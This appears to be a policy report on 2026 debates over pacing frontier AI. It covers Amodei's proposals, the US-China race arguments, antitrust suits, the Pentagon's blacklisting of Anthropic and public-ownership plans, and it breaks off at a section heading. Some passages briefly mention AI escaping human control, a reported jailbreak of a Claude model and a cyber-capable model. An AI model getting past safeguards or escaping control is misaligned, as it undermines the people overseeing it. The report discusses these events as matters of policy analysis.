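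Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that current models were worth taking the time to study.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman agreed early that afternoon and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening, according to the timeline in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

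The plan's first step is for each frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and had begun by November. A later agreement to slow down would depend on these evaluators, because a company is unlikely to hold back for long if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

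Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators who have desks at Anthropic but earn a fifth of what its staff earn would end up applying for jobs there.

Legislation would supply the missing force. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh describes them in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

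1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models and could block a release or even an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators would have employee-like access to the companies.
4. Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
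5. A qualified agency would stop companies from training or deploying models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

The 90-day waiting period would set a company's research back by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using older models. If a new model made research 50 percent faster, the work a company did in 90 days without it would have taken 60 days with it, so the rule would delay the next model by about 30 days. If the new model tripled the speed of research, the delay would be 60 days. The rule would therefore slow companies most when recursive self-improvement was strongest, which is when Amodei most wants them to slow down.

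Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for negligence even if they have complied with the law. OpenAI asked for almost the reverse in 2025, when it sought relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

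Next, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would remain separate companies rather than join an allied project. Amodei warned that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

The last and hardest step is an agreement with China. Amodei wants the United States to pursue one while keeping its export controls, and stresses that compliance would be difficult to verify. He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He says the steps need not come strictly in order, so companies and governments could begin with whichever proved easiest.

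### How much slowing the US lead allows

Amodei accepts most of the race argument. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", and in the November essay he rejects a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He disputes only the claim that every constraint does too much harm. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that the democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more than that, China could pull ahead.

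By this reasoning, a government can use some of its lead to make time for safety work, but the US has little lead to give up. Parekh reports that Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The September essay expresses hope for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If China did not slow down, a one-year American delay would erase even a 12-month lead, and a two-year delay would put China ahead by at least a year. Amodei also says that pacing need not sacrifice the US lead, but that would be true only if the delay were much shorter or China shared it.

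A longer slowdown therefore requires China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips. This explains why Amodei calls for restraint and also wants tighter export controls. He backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to Mowshowitz, and wants a crackdown on the distillation of American models. If such measures produced the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for by 2028, the US could slow down for a year and still be up to a year ahead.

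The longer lead, however, would take until 2028 to build, and Amodei fears what AI agents could do within 6 to 12 months. A slowdown before 2028 would have to rely on the lead the United States already has.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a Chinese lead would consist of or how it would become military dominance. Amodei gives the example of AI-driven drones, but drones also require factories, minerals and trained engineers, so a country could have the best model and still not have the better air force. This is a good objection to treating a few months' lead as decisive, though it would be weaker if AI soon became able to design weapons and run factories with little human help.

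Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. This criticism is less fair, because Amodei says that the Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that they could dominate the democracies even if they avoided that risk.

### The replies from Washington

Bessent had been making the case before Amodei's essay appeared. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Days before the essay, at a Breitbart event, he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that if it pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). Taken literally, these statements would justify rejecting any constraint that reduced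 the US lead at all. Bessent did not go that far, and said after the essay that companies should be accountable for what they build.

President Trump replied to the essay on 13 September. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that the government could "put guardrails" on AI, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to the news report *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

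House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", but not if they meant losing America's edge over China, which he called a national security threat. Two days later he said that a moratorium would make the country lose that edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and he agreed that a long one would let China overtake the United States. In his remark, Johnson did not say whether he would accept a two-month delay if the United States were six months ahead. Neither Johnson nor Trump gave a figure for the lead or for how much of it a particular rule would use up. The companies had also left out these figures when they opposed state laws.

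The commentator Elliot Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the United States can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by releasing the open models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. A developer cannot recall an open model after people have downloaded it, so a rule requiring that a model's owner be able to recall it would effectively ban open release. Meanwhile, people had downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. The principles Amodei published in November cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare weaker open models, but they could still prevent an American company from openly releasing a model as strong as the best closed ones.

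For years the companies had told officials that the United States must not fall behind China. When their chief executives asked to slow AI development, Trump and Johnson kept making that argument, which companies cannot simply withdraw once officials have adopted it.

The companies were only one reason that officials believed the argument about the race with China. Trump also needed it to answer people trying to block data centres, which most of the companies still wanted to build. Amodei did not try to withdraw the argument altogether. He quoted Bessent with approval and asked for tighter chip controls, so an official could accept everything he said about the danger from China and ignore his calculation of how much delay the US lead allowed.

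The chief executives had more effect on politicians who already wanted stricter rules. Hakeem Jeffries, the top Democrat in the House, called for "decisive action" to slow the pace of development, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged".

The White House adopted some of the plan. It set up the hotline with China, and the heads of AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither measure conflicts with the race argument, because a hotline doesn't delay American models and evaluators don't have to. The White House had not accepted a limit on how fast companies could advance. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's November proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

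### Slowing down without the government

David Sacks, now co-chairman of a White House advisory council, thought the executives didn't need the government's help. He wrote that if they wanted to avoid building superintelligence, the easiest way was "for you to agree not to build it". This suggestion is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that Biden's order "hamstrung" American companies against China, because a voluntary agreement among all the leading American developers would reduce the US lead as much as a law with the same terms.

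An agreement among developers to slow down could also be illegal. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, since customers then get worse products or pay more for them. Mok had remarked that the executives' messages on 12 September "almost seem coordinated". But courts usually require more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements, and the executives could have replied to a widely read essay on the day it appeared without coordinating.

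The suit made the companies' position harder, although it did not depend on China. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may end up in court. To avoid both problems, they need a law or official permission, which has to come from politicians who are worried about China.

Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety methods, but it would protect them much less if they agreed to release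 weaker models.

Altman and Greg Brockman nevertheless proposed an agreement on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. They want developers to set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Amodei wants Congress to create an agency that could stop a training run. Parekh points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that OpenAI's proposal names no role for government and no means of enforcement.

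Developers would also need a common measure of capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight is roughly equivalent, on average, to choosing the next word from eight equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could build a far more capable system while staying within the limit.

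Without government backing, the agreement would bind only the companies that signed it. A Chinese laboratory, or an American one that thought the others were cheating, could ignore the limit.

### How Chinese state media read both sides

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, denied that the executives and the officials really disagreed. Its article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who see both positions as ways to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says American companies are nervous about how quickly Chinese models have improved and want everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

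This is partly right. Amodei and Bessent both want the United States to stay ahead, and *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". But an American slowdown would help China catch up if Chinese companies did not slow down too. Ma avoids this problem by predicting that no company will slow down, but within three months Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced delays.

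The Global Times has a motive to discredit American safety proposals, since it promotes Chinese open models as the alternative. Its reading still matters to Amodei's last step, because China is less likely to join an agreement it regards as containment. He would ask Beijing to limit its laboratories while the United States kept denying them chips. China would gain slower American progress at the frontier and a lower risk of losing control of AI, but it would be agreeing to stay behind.

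Bauschard also cites a 2025 FP Analytics report's warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the lead became permanent. Export controls that gave Americans more time for safety could therefore make Chinese leaders feel they had to act sooner.

China has been open to some cooperation. Hajdari notes that it signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and has held safety talks with Washington. In July, Beijing also launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay, hoped Chinese developers would look at the same problems and agree to slow down too.

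### Whether a slowdown protects the leading firms

Sacks called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that protect it from competitors. The Global Times quotes him in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), along with a Chinese researcher who argues that established companies could absorb the cost of tests and audits while smaller ones would struggle. Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and points out that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay going public.

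An equal slowdown for everyone would favor whichever company was ahead when it began. If every developer has to wait three months, the leader keeps its place, sells its existing models for longer and spends less on the race. The licensed testing requirements would also burden any newcomer that reached the frontier. They would not apply to start-ups working on weaker models, which weakens the claim that the law would crush small companies.

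When a company delays only its own work, its competitors can use the time to catch up. By the time of his second essay, Amodei had put off the main training of Anthropic's next model from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could filter out misuse more reliably, and was moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work. According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks a long time when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

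OpenAI also accepted delays. Altman said in September that the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, and OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models that month. It may have had other reasons to put off selling shares, but pausing training risked losing ground to Anthropic and Google, which were close competitors.

These costs were limited. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, far less than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require, and Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect much lasting damage. The company had also committed to buying more than $100 billion of computing from Amazon over ten years, according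 to the Global Times. It could use that computing for customers and safety research as well as for training stronger models, but the bills would make a long slowdown expensive.

The sceptics have the most trouble explaining Amodei's positions on state laws and lawsuits. A company seeking protection through regulation would normally want one federal law that overrode stricter state rules, and immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei opposed both. He may still want a law that favours Anthropic, but he accepted more legal risk than that goal required.

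## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the 2026 plans for public ownership

In February 2026, half a year before he called for a slowdown, Dario Amodei was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Anthropic's models. Over the following months, the federal government arranged early access to new models, forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline, and discussed public shares in AI companies with those companies. The reasons officials and politicians gave for each of these steps are the best available evidence on whether fear of China motivated them.

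### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for top secret work and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

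In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) explained the refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Government agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them. He said the Pentagon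 had not accepted his offer to help improve their reliability.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement, Fortune (2026) reports. He and Amodei could both have been telling the truth about surveillance, because Amodei was worried about legal practices, such as analysing purchased data, which a clause covering all lawful uses would permit. Parnell's main objection was to letting a supplier decide. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions.

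### The threats and the blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. OpenAI had wanted priority for electrical equipment under the same law.

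Using the act this way would have come closer to nationalization than anything else in the dispute. Anthropic would have stayed privately owned, but the government would have set the terms on which it supplied its main product. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the government was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

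Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Neither man mentioned China. Trump wrote that he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

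Amodei pointed to Anthropic's stance on China as evidence of its loyalty, but it did not help. In his statement he listed what the company had done to protect the American lead, such as campaigning for chip export controls and giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. After the ban he told CBS News that "we have to defend our country from autocratic adversaries like China", according to Fortune (2026). The administration was determined to win the AI race, which could have been a reason to keep one of the country's best models in military service. But Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and within hours of the ban OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

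In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The first, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described such adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. The second, from 2018, is broader and covers any person who might manipulate a product. Amodei said the government had never applied the label to an American company before.

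Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it had insisted on limits beyond those in the law, and that it had grown more hostile in the press. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. News reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Michael's concern was whether the military could rely on a supplier that had publicly disagreed with it. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

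### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because Congress had assigned cases under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the older law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The evidence showed that once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see how the military uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Within two months of the ban, they were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

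The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, a Reuters report carried by Defense News (2026), notes that Anthropic puts the cost of the label at billions of dollars in lost business.

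The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

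The majority is right that a developer could build unwelcome limits into its next model, but so could OpenAI, Google or xAI. Anthropic differed from them in having refused the clause. There is a reasonable military argument for treating that refusal as a risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute's defence of the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) stresses the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty would justify buying from another supplier, but it is much harder to see how it justifies banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, a ban that even the appeals court did not restore.

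Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the government can dictate terms to any frontier developer that depends on military business, without owning any shares in it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's remaining label stays in force in the meantime.

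### Early access and the restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic's Mythos model gave officials a separate reason to seek closer ties with the developers. Anthropic announced in April that it would give the model only to selected organisations, because it can find security flaws for attackers as well as defenders. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* that by restricting access, Anthropic conceded the central premise behind state control, that some models are too consequential for companies to launch like ordinary products.

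On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invites frontier developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Trump had backed out of another order, reportedly a stronger one, a few weeks earlier. Triolo notes that the June order rejects a licensing system, so companies do not need permission to release a model. Officials test the models against classified benchmarks and promise confidentiality.

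*Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the administration said in August it had finished the framework for these tests but did not reveal its contents. Companies may not feel free to decline. Triolo cites reports that several executives believe the government now expects early access to their models, whether or not the order requires it.

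The stated purpose of the review was to find national security risks, especially cyberattacks. Wanting to beat China is not an obvious reason for such a review, since it can only delay American releases. But a delay of at most 30 days would shorten the American lead only slightly, and not at all if companies run their own final tests during the same month. Senator Bernie Sanders noticed the change in an administration whose allies had warned for years that regulation would slow American innovation, saying "Even these guys are beginning to catch on" (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*).

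On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further, issuing an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government believed it knew of a "jailbreak", a way to get around the model's safeguards, but had given no evidence or details. Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic maintained that the problem was too limited to justify such a broad restriction, which proved temporary.

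Although this was an export control, China seems to have played only a small part in the decision. Triolo thinks it unlikely that officials acted mainly on secret evidence of Chinese access to Mythos's capabilities. Export-control law may have been the fastest tool available to officials who had no general power to block a release. On Triolo's account, cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the process, and it remained unclear who had the authority to decide.

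Opponents of the directive did bring up China. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators complained of the administration's "unpredictable approach", citing the directive and a separate request that OpenAI release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. They argued that customers who feared losing an American model without warning would switch to Chinese ones.

Unlike the companies, the senators asked for clearer rules, not fewer. They probably exaggerated the effect, though. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, but he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made matters worse.

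### Proposals for public shares

On the day Trump signed the June order, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Three days later, Trump said the public might become a "partner" of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. His idea resembled one that Sam Altman had first pitched to him in early 2025, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. OpenAI had published its own version, a "Public Wealth Fund", in April 2026. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed full public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies failed in the market.

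| Proposal | Public share | How the public would get it | Public control | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50 percent | A one-time tax that companies pay in shares | Voting rights and board seats | Sharing AI's wealth; blocking decisions that harm Americans |
| President Trump's "partnership" | No figure | Companies hand over shares voluntarily | None specified | Letting Americans profit from AI, so that they like it better |
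| OpenAI's offer, reported in July | 5 percent | The company gives the shares away | None specified | Giving citizens a stake in growth from AI |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan | All of OpenAI and Anthropic | The government takes over after a market failure | Congress oversees national laboratories | Developing AI as a public good |

Senator Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year, Tom's Hardware reports. For about 340 million people, that is $340 billion a year, or roughly 5 percent of the fund. OpenAI and xAI were losing money, so the payments would have to come from more profitable companies or from selling shares, and selling shares would gradually reduce the public's votes. At the $852 billion valuation given in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), that stake would be worth about $43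 billion, or a one-time payment of about $125 per American.

These plans differ mainly in how much control they give the government. Sanders wants the government to hold half of the voting shares so that it can stop companies from harming people. Altman met him for nearly an hour in June and said he supported public equity but not a 50 percent stake. A voluntary gift of 5 percent would leave OpenAI's management in charge. It might also make officials less willing to regulate the company, since a strict rule that lowered its share price would cost the government money.

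Trump's reasons were popularity and money. He told reporters that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest to "a dealmaker's eye for profit". The government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the shares had risen nearly 400 percent by the following July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The administration obtained the Intel stake under an existing law that subsidises chip factories, but a stake in AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that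 Anthropic stayed out of the plan.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Schneier and Sanders, bases its case for national laboratories on the companies' weak finances. It argues that models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give similar ones away. Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the companies if investors lose confidence in them. The companies' research would move to national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

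Schneier and Sanders present China as a reason the companies might go bankrupt, and hardly at all as a danger to the United States. They propose a public takeover as a way to leave the race, with scientific cooperation in place of competition, limits on computing for training, and civil-service pay for researchers. Anyone who thinks the United States must stay ahead would object to the last two, because the laboratories would train fewer large models and the best researchers might leave. This does not much trouble Schneier and Sanders, because they regard AGI as a fanciful goal.

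None of these plans had taken effect by early December 2026. Congress had not passed Senator Sanders's bill, and the talks on a stake in OpenAI, which were at an early stage in July, had not led to a deal. The market failure that would trigger the plan for national laboratories had not happened.

### Replies from the industry and its allies

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, had been expecting nationalization for months. At an Andreessen Horowitz conference, he warned that AI companies would provoke it if they took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, according to Wilkins in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. In June he said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". He also advised companies to stop boasting that AI had let them fire much of their workforce, since some had other reasons for the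 layoffs.

Karp sells software to the Pentagon, so he gains if other developers cooperate with it. Still, he predicted that layoffs and refusals to work with the military, rather than fear of China, would lead to a takeover, even though he has long said that America must win the AI race. Lichtenberg reports that technology companies had already laid off more than 142,000 people in 2026, and that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20 percent from its 2024 peak.

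Altman was more relaxed about the idea. Shortly after the government blacklisted Anthropic, he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. The remarks Wilkins quotes do not mention China, unlike Altman's 2017 pitch for public money. Casey Newton of Platformer thought Altman did not want the government to nationalize AI companies, at least for now, and that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon might relieve the pressure.

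David Sacks attacked public ownership on the day Trump endorsed it. He said he could "almost support" Senator Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax" on chief executives who had frightened the public about jobs, but he feared it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. A government that controlled AI, he wrote, could rewrite history, enforce conformity and put Americans under mass surveillance. He argued that beating China would not amount to winning the race if the United States ended up with a "CCP-style social credit system", in which the state rewards approved behaviour.

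Sacks had used the race with China to oppose regulation, but here he set a limit on what the race could justify. Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one depends on how the American government would use AI. His fear of mass surveillance closely resembles the concern behind the first of Amodei's two refusals, although Sacks was writing about ownership and Amodei about a contract.

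In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects to every form of public ownership. He describes markets as a way to discover which ideas work, as companies try competing ones and customers choose among them. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He lists national competitiveness among the things at risk, but puts more weight on innovation and freedom. He prefers to deal with AI's harms and share its profits through broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

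This objection applies most strongly to Senator Sanders's bill, under which public directors would help make such decisions. A small stake without votes would not by itself require officials to make any. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, gives a reason to worry about a small stake too: the government is already the industry's customer and regulator, and if it also shares in the profits, it will want a say in how companies make them. The institute adds that AI companies are helping to design these arrangements, which fits OpenAI's behaviour better than Anthropic's.

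### Triolo's stages and triggers

Triolo expects the American government to take control gradually, in three stages, without necessarily taking ownership:

1. **Visibility.** Developers report on their models, computing clusters and safety incidents, and the government evaluates the models. President Biden's 2023 order had already used the Defense Production Act to require some of these reports.
2. **Conditional permission.** The government gains access to frontier training runs, restricts who may use certain models, and has a say over dangerous cyber and biological capabilities.
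3. **Operational integration.** Developers build models in classified programmes and depend on military contracts, while the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for hardware and power.

Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. On this scale, the June order belongs to the first stage and the Fable 5 directive to the second. But Claude was running on classified networks well before either, so parts of the third stage were already in place. Triolo thinks the industry will most likely resemble defence contracting, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in emergencies.

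He lists four triggers that could push Washington towards the third stage or beyond it:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in hacking, biology or automated research.
- Regulators lose sight of what developers are doing, and learn of a major training run or jump in capability too late.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models and demands guaranteed access to them.
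- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough, a large loophole in controls on foreign computing, or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its armed forces in a way that threatens the American advantage.

Triolo treats Mythos, which led to the June order and the dispute over Fable 5, as an early case of the first trigger. Military dependence explains much of the Pentagon's anger at Anthropic. Neither development required a Chinese breakthrough. Triolo's triggers also leave out the public anger over jobs and wealth that Karp feared. That anger did more than any security event to produce the proposals for public shares.

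Two events since the start of 2025 come close to the fourth trigger, but neither led the government to take control of American developers. After DeepSeek released R1, Trump and Sacks called for less regulation. The November 2026 scandal over rented chips exposed the kind of foreign computing loophole Triolo describes, and the Commerce Department responded by tightening export licences.

The National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, so the government wants reliable access to the best models partly to use them against China. Officials may also have had motives they did not state. Triolo thinks the rivalry with China gives every advance in AI a national security meaning, and that Beijing will increasingly regard American developers as part of a national security project. A congressional commission cited China in 2024 when it called for a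 "Manhattan Project" for AI, but the main ownership plans of 2026 did not take up that reasoning. A Chinese model clearly ahead of the American ones would be a harder test, because officials could no longer assume that private companies were winning.

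## Earlier industries that invoked a foreign rival

The main 2026 plans for public ownership of AI companies made little use of China as an argument. But fear of a foreign rival helped bring American companies together in radio after the First World War, in communications satellites in the 1960s and in semiconductors in the 1980s. Between 2018 and 2022, the largest internet companies instead cited China to try to stop Congress from breaking them up or restricting how they treated competitors.

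### Radio and Britain, 1919

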